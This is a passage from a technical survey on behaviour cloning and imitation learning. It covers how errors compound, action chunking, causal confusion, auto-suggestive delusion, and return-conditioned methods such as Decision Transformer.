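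They also prove that methods like DAgger can't improve on this result in general. In their example, which has two situations, two actions and two possible demonstrators, any learner loses at least a constant times $T/m$, even if it can question the demonstrator as it goes and a single mistake loses at most one point. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already shown that querying the demonstrator doesn't help in the worst case. Querying can still help in particular cases, such as when the demonstrator's opening move is very complicated but the correction for a bad opening is simple. A cloner has to learn the opening, while DAgger can learn the correction instead.

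Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps, scaling rewards to keep the demonstrator's total fixed. The cloned walking robot's shortfall didn't grow with the horizon, and the shortfall in the Atari game shrank slightly. The shortfall grew in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, because longer strings require a more complicated policy, and a measure of the demonstrator network's complexity rose with the length. Every learner in these tests had the same architecture as its demonstrator, which ensured that $\Pi$ contained the right policy, but nobody can match architectures this way when the demonstrator is a person.

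### When the model cannot represent the demonstrator

Suppose that even the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the demonstrator on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps. Foster and colleagues show that cloning which minimises the number of wrong actions then has a guarantee of the form

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; RT\left(\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{m} + \varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right)$$

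and that this is the best possible in general. More recordings shrink the first term but not the second. If every step can earn a point, what remains is $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}T^2$, the old quadratic bound, now with an error rate that no amount of data can lower.

Cloning with the log loss avoids the extra factor of $T$ if some policy in $\Pi$ is close to the demonstrator over whole episodes, as measured by the chi-squared divergence. But this condition is hard to meet in long tasks. If the steps are independent and each contributes a divergence of 0.001, the total is 0.11 after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000.

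*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the 2025 paper that treats text generation as imitation, studies this case. It compares a trained model's error with that of the best model in its class and proves that, for any objective built from next-token predictions, the ratio between them grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. A learner with unlimited computing time could keep the ratio constant, so the recordings contain enough information and the difficulty is in extracting it. This result is the best theoretical support for LeCun's worry, though the proven growth is much slower than exponential.

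### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A steering angle can be slightly off, whereas a token either matches the demonstrator's or doesn't. Foster and colleagues' theorem for deterministic demonstrators counts only exact matches as agreement, so it treats 3.01 degrees as a complete disagreement with 3.00. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a learner's average distance from the right action falls as $1/m$ while its actions still almost never match exactly. The theorem then guarantees nothing, and small errors may compound.

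Their main result concerns environments that seem harmless because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, whether the system runs by itself or the demonstrator controls it. In some of these tasks, a simple imitator's error in use after $T$ steps is still at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times its training error, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A simple imitator here is a policy that responds smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and is either deterministic or adds the same kind of noise in every state.

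The proof puts the learner in one of two worlds that produce identical recordings. The recordings never show how the demonstrator corrects a sideways error, so the learner has to choose its own correction, $a$, per unit of error. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies the error by $1.5 + a$ in the first world and by $a - 0.875$ in the second. The demonstrator cancels the error in one step by using $a = -1.5$ in the first world and $a = 0.875$ in the second. A learner that uses $-1.5$ in the second world multiplies the error by $-2.375$ at each step, so it swings from side to side more and more widely. The best compromise, $a = -0.3125$, multiplies the size of the error by about 1.19 per step in either world, which makes it about 5,400 times larger after 50 steps. Taking no action would let the error die out, but the learner would then fail to copy the actions that the recordings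 show.

The result covers every training method that uses only the demonstrator's data, including offline RL with known rewards. Levine's remedy therefore doesn't avoid it unless the recordings also include worse behaviour. Simchowitz and colleagues do find several ways out:

- A policy with memory can work out which world it is in from what its first actions did. Even without doing so, it can alternate between the two corrections, because one of them will cancel the error.
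- A policy can choose between the corrections at random. In a one-dimensional version of the problem it has an even chance of removing the error at each step, and once the error is gone it stays gone.
- A policy that changes abruptly with the size of the error can achieve the same effect without memory or randomness.
- If the recordings are spread over enough nearby situations, they reveal the right correction, and even plain cloning avoids exponential growth.

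Diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, have the right kind of randomness, and policies that commit to several actions at a time aren't memoryless. In simulations of the hard case, both did better than ordinary cloning. The ordinary clone performed worse in use even as its validation loss improved. It ended up doing worse than random movements, because the environment damped the effects of those movements.

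Errors can be worse if the environment itself amplifies disturbances, as when a pole is balanced on a fingertip. In some such systems, the error can double at every step until it reaches its maximum, regardless of the algorithm or the complexity of the policy, and only different data can help. All these theorems show that hard tasks exist, but not that they are common. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, yet its shortfall didn't grow over 500 steps.

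### Acting in chunks

In action chunking, a common practice in robotics, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why this can reduce errors even though the robot acts without feedback for part of the time. In a stable environment, disturbances fade by themselves, and the danger comes from a flawed policy that keeps reacting to its own errors. Chunking reduces this danger by making the policy react less often.

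As a rough illustration, suppose that each time a robot looks at its surroundings, its policy triples its deviation from the right path, and the environment then shrinks that deviation by 10% per step. A robot that looks at every step multiplies its deviation by 2.7 each time. One that carries out a chunk of 11 actions between looks multiplies it by $3 \times 0.9^{11} \approx 0.94$ per chunk, so the deviation gradually disappears. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total error is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task runs. The required chunk length is modest because it grows only with the logarithm of the quantities that describe the system. The guarantee requires the robot to carry out the chunk, so predicting many actions and using only the first isn't enough.

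The theorem requires an environment that is stable without feedback from the policy. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only chooses a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and corrects for small disturbances.

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the recordings instead. While the demonstrator performs the task, the engineer adds random noise to the movements but records the actions the demonstrator intended. The demonstrator has to keep correcting for the noise, so the recordings include recoveries from small disturbances. Some episodes should stay free of noise, or the learner will imitate a slightly displaced version of the task. This method prevents errors from compounding if the demonstrator can recover from small disturbances and certain smoothness assumptions hold. On a simulated running robot, it did about as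 well as methods that repeatedly consult the demonstrator. It resembles Pomerleau's shifted images, and it counts as imitation-only training because the engineer collects all the data before the learner acts.

Stability may not fully explain why chunking works. Some actions in a chunk respond to an observation several steps old. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy trained to choose single actions from old observations can often match chunking. Such a policy still makes a new decision at every step, so it has as many chances to go wrong as an ordinary clone.

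### Failure with unlimited data

Experiments with real robots can't easily show whether errors would stop compounding with enough data, because human demonstrations are expensive. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) avoids this problem by using OCBench, a set of 28 simulated manipulation tasks with scripted demonstrators. The scripts imitate human movement by following smooth paths, varying their grip and speed, and occasionally making a mistake and recovering. A single graphics processor can generate up to 200,000 steps a second, so the learner can train on new demonstrations indefinitely.

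On two of the simpler tasks, policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely even with this unlimited supply of data, while policies that carried out chunks of 25 actions did well. Scarce data and overfitting therefore can't explain the failure, which means the part of Foster and colleagues' bound that shrinks with $m$ was no longer the problem.

Park and Levine tested two other explanations. The first was that frequent decisions compound errors. A policy that decided at every step from observations up to nine steps old did well, though not as well as chunking, which suggests that frequent decisions alone don't cause the trouble. The second was that the demonstrator follows a plan that the current situation doesn't reveal. For example, a demonstrator may plan to move an arm round an object from the left, and a memoryless imitator that sees the arm halfway there may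 switch to the right, then back again. The imitator's model class then doesn't contain the demonstrator. When the researchers removed the hidden plans by making the scripts choose a new plan at every step, the gap between the two kinds of policy narrowed but didn't close, so both causes probably contribute.

Giving the policy a history of recent states lowered the training loss but made performance worse, even though the history should reveal much of the hidden plan. One possible reason is causal confusion, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action rather than respond to the situation. Another is that longer inputs can differ from the training data in more ways.

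More data could also make policies worse. On one task, policies trained on 10,000 episodes did slightly but significantly better than those trained on 50,000, and on another task, policies trained on 10,000 did better than those trained on 30,000. Earlier researchers who had seen this suspected that their larger datasets differed in kind from the smaller ones. Park and Levine drew both large and small datasets from the same source, averaged over four samples, and still found the effect. It also persisted in networks four times as large, with 540 million parameters, so limited capacity isn't a sufficient explanation. A different measure of prediction error didn't account for it either. Park and Levine suspect that a policy that overfits stays closer to a particular recorded movement and so drifts less, but they haven't tested this directly.

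They also rescaled the inputs without changing the information in them. Training and validation losses were almost identical, but success rates differed greatly. The policies' errors in situations they reached themselves tracked their success much better than validation loss did. The demonstrators were scripted and the tasks simulated, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people. But the results show that a cloned policy can predict its demonstrator very well on an unlimited number of recorded episodes and still fail when it acts.

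### When the premise holds

Errors compound most severely when actions are continuous, the environment amplifies small deviations, and the recordings contain only undisturbed demonstrations. No algorithm can then guarantee success on long tasks. Errors also compound, though less severely, when the model can't represent the demonstrator and mistakes are hard to undo, and more data of the same kind won't fix this. They don't compound when a single model can represent a deterministic demonstrator choosing among discrete actions. They may not compound in continuous control either, if the policy acts in chunks in a stable environment or the recordings include enough recoveries. Engineers can collect recordings with recoveries before training, so compounding is a serious defect of many datasets and policies but not a general limit on imitation. Language models avoid the problem of nearly correct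 actions because their tokens are discrete, but no model represents its human writers exactly, so how far its errors compound depends largely on how well it has learned to correct them.

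## Whether recorded behaviour teaches cause and effect

Park and Levine suggested that one reason their policies acted worse with a longer history was causal confusion, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it. A learner with this problem sees everything it needs but uses the wrong part. Recordings can also mislead when the demonstrator acted on information that the learner never gets. Only this hidden information could support the claim that no amount of recorded behaviour teaches cause and effect.

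### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking from the light, while one trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to predict it from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian. Both networks fit the recordings, but only the second can drive.

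Suppose a recording has 100 frames, the driver brakes for an obstacle in frames 41 to 60, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on predicts 98 of the 100 actions correctly. It misses only frame 41, where the braking starts, and frame 61, where it stops. When this policy drives the car itself, the light starts off and stays off, so the car never brakes.

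De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard control tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In three Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. Policies without the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of recordings grew, while those given it needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the number predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a simulated city. A driving policy given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one without it, but drove about half as far (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

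"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes training one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset contains the real causes. The learner can try different subsets in the environment and compare the total rewards, or ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions. In the simpler tasks, a few tens of trial episodes were enough. But the rewards and the demonstrator's new answers are not in the original recordings, so this method goes beyond imitation-only training.

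Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reply that the problem is distribution shift, not causality. A confounder misleads because it is hidden, and in these tests the learner sees every variable. In the braking example, the driver brakes in frame 41, which shows an obstacle but no light, and doesn't brake in frame 61, which shows the light but no obstacle. A policy that uses the obstacle gets all 100 frames right, so with enough such frames and a flexible enough model, training should favour it over a policy that uses the light. In their account, the learner fails because it depends on a feature that its own mistakes will change, and each mistake then makes the next more likely.

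If they are right, better coverage and better models would fix the problem. They show that even when the model can't represent the demonstrator exactly, cloning's shortfall grows only in proportion to the horizon, as long as the demonstrator sometimes visits every situation the learner will reach. But they concede that a hidden confounder would make a cloned policy fail even with infinite data.

The braking example depends on frames 41 and 61, and some datasets have no comparable frames. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a network component that can reproduce part of its training target exactly by copying its own input. Because copying fits that part perfectly, more data of the same kind can't discourage it. The paper also lists cars that stay stopped because they were already stopped, and robots that respond to the camera angle and ignore their instructions.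 Each problem has needed either its own fix or the general but laborious remedy of asking the demonstrator again. Some fixes stay within imitation-only training. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses policies that repeat their last action, and its learner never interacts with the environment during training.

### Whether scale reduces causal confusion

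Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, began with a small version of the brake light problem. The input says whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake was on in the previous frame, and it includes three random numbers as distractions. All the recordings show perfect driving. The researchers then gave the trained policy two unusual inputs and compared its probabilities of braking:

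$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light, no obstacle})$$

If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, then $c$ is about 4.6, and a policy that follows the light instead has a negative $c$. A linear model can express the right rule, but training one from a random start made no progress towards it. Networks with more layers all came close to the right rule, and deeper ones learned it faster. This supports Spencer and colleagues, because the recordings had enough information to learn the right rule, and the choice of model determined whether training found it.

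They then trained game-playing models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on up to about 7,000 hours of human play. The input contained both the screen and the player's past actions, so a model could do well on the recordings by repeating the last action. To measure how much a model used the screen, the researchers replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the actions alone, and recorded how much the predictions changed. This score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except on the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

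The score shows only that larger models depend more on the screen, and they could still depend on the wrong things there. A policy that relied on a brake light on the screen would score well. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. The project's full dataset wasn't purely passive, since less than 1% of it came from people who took over when a trained policy got stuck.

Other results are less encouraging. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) reports that the model released by Yue and colleagues averaged 0.037 on five game tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a general-purpose commercial model, averaged 0.473. The scores don't show how much of this gap came from causal confusion and how much from unfamiliar games. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) increased the training data for a cloned policy in a table game from 80,000 steps to 5 million. The policy touched the ball more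 often and reacted more like the demonstrator, but its results didn't improve. However, its network had only two layers of 64 units, and it failed because it drifted into unfamiliar positions, not because it relied on a misleading cue.

Language models also get better at questions about interventions when they train on more such questions, as *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) found. But those models trained on their own correct solutions, which is a form of trial and error, so the result is weak evidence for imitation. The case for scale is strongest for correcting the habit of repeating the last action, and even there the recordings must include situations where repeating it is wrong.

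### What only the demonstrator could see

If no hidden factor influenced both the recorded actions and their results, some cloned policy can match the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this guarantee and a driving example in which a hidden factor removes it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe a consequence of such factors that they call auto-suggestive delusion. In recordings of well-informed people, each action is evidence of what the person knew. A model trained on these recordings can draw the same inference from its own actions, even though it acted without that knowledge.

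Their example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. Let $\Theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, and $A$ the number of the box that someone opens. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The demonstrator knows where it is and always opens the right box, but the recordings show only which box the demonstrator opened and what was inside. If the demonstrator opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

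$$P(\Theta=1 \mid A=1) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right for as long as the demonstrator does the choosing.

When the model itself has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it opens each box half the time, which matches the recordings. But the same formula then gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in whichever box the model picked, when the true probability is still one half.

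The mistake is to treat an action that the model produced as if it were an action that the model had observed. Statisticians mark the difference with the do-operator. $P(\Theta \mid A=1)$ is the probability after seeing someone open box 1, while $P(\Theta \mid do(A=1))$ is the probability after making that action happen from outside, regardless of its usual causes. A driver who pulls over gives other people evidence of a siren, but nobody can learn whether there is a siren by pulling over. In the calculation, an intervention removes the link from $\Theta$ to $A$ and leaves everything else in place:

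$$P(\Theta=1 \mid do(A=1)) = P(\Theta=1) = \tfrac12$$

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(A=1)) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$$

The agent can still learn from what it finds in the box, which is an ordinary observation.

Making this correction requires knowing that the prize's position influenced the demonstrator's choice. The recordings don't establish that, because they would look the same if a helper put the prize in whichever box the demonstrator opened, and in that case the model's certainty would be correct. Suppose the agent can also pay a fifth of the prize's value to look inside first. If the prize is already in place, looking raises the expected gain from 0.5 to 0.8 of the prize's value, but if the helper will supply the prize anyway, the payment is wasted. The two environments therefore produce identical recordings but call for different actions, which is what a proof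 of the second premise requires.

A single choice between the boxes does no harm, because the model can't do better than half anyway. The harm comes when it has to choose repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the model begins by pulling arm 3, which isn't the best, and wins nothing. If it treats its own pull as evidence, the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm, change by a factor of

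$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} = 2$$

The first fraction is the evidence from the pull, and the second is the evidence from the missing reward. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%, but it rises to 33%. Each further pull of arm 3 at least doubles the odds that it is best, even if it never gives a reward.

In two of three 20-pull runs with this method, the model settled on the wrong arm, and in one of those it never tried the best arm. In three runs that treated past pulls as interventions, the model explored more and found the best arm every time. Six runs are very few, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic. This failure differs from causal confusion because the model can predict the demonstrator perfectly and still go wrong, so a larger network or more recordings of the same kind won't help. A related confusion about the model's own future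 choices can arise when a user asks it for a good outcome.

For a language model, the hidden factor is whatever the writer knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that can't see the menu. It tells a customer that there are cheeseburgers, then treats that sentence as if it came from someone who had read the menu. When the customer corrects it, it agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says again that there are cheeseburgers. The conversation is invented, not an experiment, but the mechanism applies to any model that reads its own output as though an informed person had written it.

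### A remedy that needs the demonstrator

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. At each step, the learner predicts the demonstrator's action, then chooses and carries out its own. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden factor, reveals what they would have done, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. The episode continues from the learner's choice. Over many episodes, the learner's own actions stop being a guide to the hidden factor, so it learns to rely on the results of those actions instead.

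Recordings can't replace the demonstrator in counterfactual teaching. If the learner opens box 2 and the recording shows someone opening box 1, the rest of the recording doesn't show what the learner would have found. Switching to a recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else that time. The problem remains even if the dataset contains every possible sequence of actions and results. Counterfactual teaching resembles DAgger, but a learner that predicted the demonstrator perfectly would have little use for DAgger and would still need counterfactual teaching.

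They also concede that the problem is often small. A photograph of a kitchen may reveal what the cook is making, and a long prompt may reveal most of what its writer knew. If a label on the boxes identifies the prize correctly 99% of the time, a model that follows the label with complete certainty is overconfident by only one percentage point. If the agent has no such clue and can't collect more data, the error can be large.

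The examples of the boxes and the slot machine also assume that the demonstrator already knows the answer, but the people in recordings often don't. A mechanic looking for a fault tries something, watches what happens and decides what to try next. If the recording includes everything the mechanic saw, the mechanic's actions reveal nothing about the fault beyond what the recording already shows. Treating those actions as observations then gives the same result as treating them as interventions, and the delusion disappears.

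### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested whether an imitator can learn to investigate in this way. They wanted it to learn a strategy for discovering causes that it could use on new systems after training. They didn't expect it to learn every causal fact from the recordings.

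Each system had five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. The links, their strengths and the amount of noise changed in every episode. The agent first had five steps to experiment. At each step, it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and observe all five. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and had to choose the best intervention. If D affects E with strength 1.5, for example, setting D to 4 raises the average of E to about 6. The demonstrator was a program that intervened on each variable in turn and then used the results to pursue the goal. The agent learned only to predict the program's actions, from so many recordings that no episode repeated.

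As an important control, D never affected E in training, even through other variables, but it affected E strongly in the tests. The agent had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, so it couldn't simply transfer what it knew about one pair of variables to another. It still earned close to the maximum reward, including in tests where D was the best variable to change.

Simpler strategies can also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four of them. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another chose the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, reversing the experiment's sign if the change was downward. The other two used correlations, with and without adjusting for the remaining variables. The agent's choices matched the best policy significantly more often than they matched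 any of these four strategies.

When the researchers removed the five experimental steps, or let the agent watch the variables without changing them, it did much worse, even on the kinds of system it had seen in training. Cutting the number of different patterns of links in the main training set from 1,277 to 428 made the agent generalise less well, and with 195 it did poorly and began to overfit. An agent trained on systems with only linear effects still earned over 75% of the maximum reward on nonlinear ones.

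In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to experiment only on those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training. In another test, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward for choosing objects in a simulated room. It learned much better if it also had to predict short written explanations of each result. Explanations could also make up for recordings in which all three features always pointed to the same object. Agents trained on these recordings later chose by whichever feature, such as shape or texture, their explanations had described.

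The language-model test gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the rewarded feature was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. The model then had to experiment on new objects to discover that the third feature now mattered. It could do this only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers chose each prompt from ten candidates by testing them only on games about the two familiar features, so the choice didn't give away the answer. The ability was somewhat fragile, and performance fell drastically when texture was the feature never rewarded in the examples and the experiments in the examples stopped as soon as the right feature was found.

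These results are evidence against an argument by Judea Pearl, who made the do-operator standard in causal inference. In a passage that Lampinen and colleagues quote, Pearl argues that a system which only optimises some property of observed data can't get beyond associations. They reply that data that a learner only observes can still record other people's interventions. The experimental results in a scientific paper, for example, are still evidence about cause and effect for someone who only reads the paper. The internet is full of such material, from laboratory reports to accounts of fixing a computer program.

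The results show that the second premise is false as a claim about all recorded behaviour. They don't refute Ortega and colleagues, because here the learner sees the demonstrator's whole investigation. How far the ability extends is less certain, because the systems were small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops, and the demonstrator was nearly perfect. Lampinen and colleagues themselves expect agents with active training to develop more robust strategies.

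### What capable agents must have learned

Critics of imitation sometimes argue that an agent needs a causal model to cope with change. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem to this effect. The theorem covers an agent that makes one decision, such as a diagnosis, which doesn't alter the environment. The agent must do almost as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to the variables around it, without retraining, though it may know what has changed. For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct which variables affect which, and how strongly. The error in the reconstruction shrinks as the agent approaches the best possible performance.

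The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a lamp is on. It knows that someone will switch the lamp on with probability $q$ and otherwise leave it alone. If the lamp is normally on with probability $p$, a perfect agent bets on "on" once $q + (1-q)p$ exceeds one half. If the agent changes its bet at $q = 0.2$, we can infer that $p = 0.375$. Combining many such inferences recovers the whole network of causes.

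Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act repeatedly and can pursue many goals. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. Suppose that for every goal made of up to $n$ steps, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability $P$ of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

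$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11 when $n = 51$ and at most about 0.05 when $n = 201$. An agent that can achieve only immediate goals need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully visible environments.

The two theorems concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent that pursues new goals in one environment needs to know what its actions lead to, but it doesn't always need to know which of two simultaneous variables caused the other. That causal knowledge is necessary when an agent must cope with changes to the environment.

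Both theorems assume a capable agent and derive what it must have learned, so neither shows that imitation fails. They apply however the agent was trained, so an imitator that met the conditions would contain the same model as an agent trained by RL. They count against imitation only if recordings can't supply that model. Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can learn a causal model that its data leave undetermined, and that records of two correlated variables usually don't settle which causes the other. But this applies equally to offline RL, and recordings of experiments contain more than correlations. The 2024 theorem concerns agents that must adapt at once, so it doesn't cover the agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained, which can run five experiments first.

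A test by Richens and colleagues also shows that an agent can learn a world model from fixed data alone. They trained an agent on recordings of random actions in an environment with 20 states, and longer recordings made it competent at longer goals. Copying those actions would have produced a random agent, so the test supports learning from static data more than imitation. However, they expect that agents will need some learning after deployment in environments that nobody can model accurately beforehand. That would limit any agent whose training ends before deployment, including one trained by RL in a simulator.

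## Asking a predictor for a good outcome

The imitator's loss function contains no goal, but a user may be able to supply one after training by asking for a good outcome, as Jang proposed. The simplest way to do this is to specify the episode's total reward, called its return. Return conditioning is therefore a clear test of the third premise, that prediction supplies no goal.

### Rewards as requests

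Ordinary RL often predicts the reward that an action will bring. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving a network the desired reward and a deadline as inputs and training it to output the action. Any stretch of a recording shows actions that obtained a certain reward in a certain time, so it can be labeled afterward as a correct response to a command for that reward and deadline. A single run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such stretches, and runs that scored badly can be used too, as correct responses to commands for low reward.

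Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built the first working version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). One agent learned to land a simulated spacecraft, and its scores correlated at about 0.98 with the scores requested. However, the training was not imitation-only, because the agents kept collecting new episodes by requesting returns at or above the average return of their best episodes so far.

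*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) applied the idea to fixed datasets. It trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded episodes, each turned into one long sequence. Every step $t$ adds the return-to-go $\hat R_t$, then the state $s_t$, then the action $a_t$. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, so if the rewards were 0, 3 and 2, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 2. The model learns to predict each action from the current return-to-go and state, along with the recent steps before them. At test time the future rewards are unknown, so the user enters a target return, such as 5, and the starting state. The model outputs an action, the environment responds with a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step.

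In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, Decision Transformer outperformed both plain cloning and CQL, then a leading offline RL method. They tested it on D4RL, a collection of recorded runs by simulated robots, with scores scaled so that an expert would get 100. Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on the walking, running and hopping tasks, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for plain cloning. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key long before it reached the door. The training data were 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. Plain cloning succeeded 1.6% of the time, CQL 13.3% and Decision Transformer 94.6%.

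The third premise is therefore false if it means a request can never direct a predictor towards a goal. But cloning only the successful episodes worked just as well on the key task, at 95.1%, so the request may have done little more than filter the data.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such a model would do with unlimited data and a perfect fit. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the recordings and $g$ is the requested return, then

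$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

where both probabilities describe what happened to the demonstrators. The model favours actions that often came before $g$ in the recordings, but these may not be the actions that would earn the most reward now.

### When success was luck

Suppose gamble A pays 10 points one time in ten and loses 10 points otherwise, while B always pays 5. A user who wants as many points as possible asks for 10. Only A has ever paid 10, so the model always chooses A, and its average result is

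$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -8$$

Asking for 5 would solve the problem here, because A never yields exactly 5. But the right request can still fail if a gamble sometimes yields the same reward as the safe choice. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble yields 1 half the time and averages −2.5. If the recordings contain both equally often, a third of the episodes that yielded 1 were lucky gambles. A model asked for 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

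Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case in which no request makes the model reliably choose the good action. Suppose, for illustration, that the good action wins 90% of the time but the demonstrators chose it in only 10% of episodes, and otherwise chose a bad action that wins 10% of the time. Each action then produces wins in 9% of all episodes, so a model asked for a win chooses each half the time. It wins 50% of episodes, much better than the demonstrators' 18% but well short of the 90% it would get by always choosing the good action. The only other outcome to ask for is a loss. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would contain the same proportions.

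Schmidhuber had already recognised the problem and suggested using expected rewards as commands in environments with an element of chance. Calculating expected rewards can require dynamic programming, which works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that follow it. Schmidhuber acknowledges that this brings back central parts of traditional RL.

### Good halves of different episodes

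A request for a good outcome can also fail when chance plays no part. Suppose one group of recordings shows travellers who start at home. Half go to the park, and half go to the station, where they all take the wrong train. In a second group, the travellers start at the office, and all of them go to the station and take the right train. Someone at home who had seen all the recordings would know to go to the station and take the right train.

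A return-conditioned model can't infer this, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues show with an example that has the same structure. Nobody who started at home succeeded, so a request for success from there matches no recording, and the formula is undefined. A request for failure sends the traveller to the station half the time. If the user then asks for success at the station, a policy without memory will take the right train. Decision Transformer would still have no matching recording, because its input includes the journey from home, and nobody with that history took the right train.

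Offline RL solves this by estimating the value of each action from the best that can follow it. In an environment without chance, the rule is

$$Q(s,a) = r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where $s'$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to. If the right train is worth 1, then being at the station is worth 1, and so is going there from home. It makes no difference that the two steps come from different people's recordings. Levine's support agent combined the skills of two experts in the same way. Researchers call this trajectory stitching.

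Without stitching, the data must include whole episodes that went well, and these can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task of $T$ steps in which a return-conditioned model needs about $10^{T/2}$ recorded episodes to beat its demonstrators, or ten billion for 20 steps. Offline RL needs only enough examples of the individual steps.

A neural network might still find the right route by generalising. To test this, Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded a simulated object moving around a wall, but no single recording covered the whole path to the goal. A memoryless return-conditioned network did almost as well as offline RL, while Decision Transformer failed completely. When they added recordings that led away from the useful path, the memoryless network failed too. It had apparently been following the most common behaviour until it reached a point where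 the recordings led to the goal.

Offline RL isn't always the better choice, because its value estimates can become unstable. It did better on most of the benchmark datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, especially mazes that required stitching, but Decision Transformer beat it on a set of only 25 human demonstrations of handling a pen.

### An opening move for someone else's game

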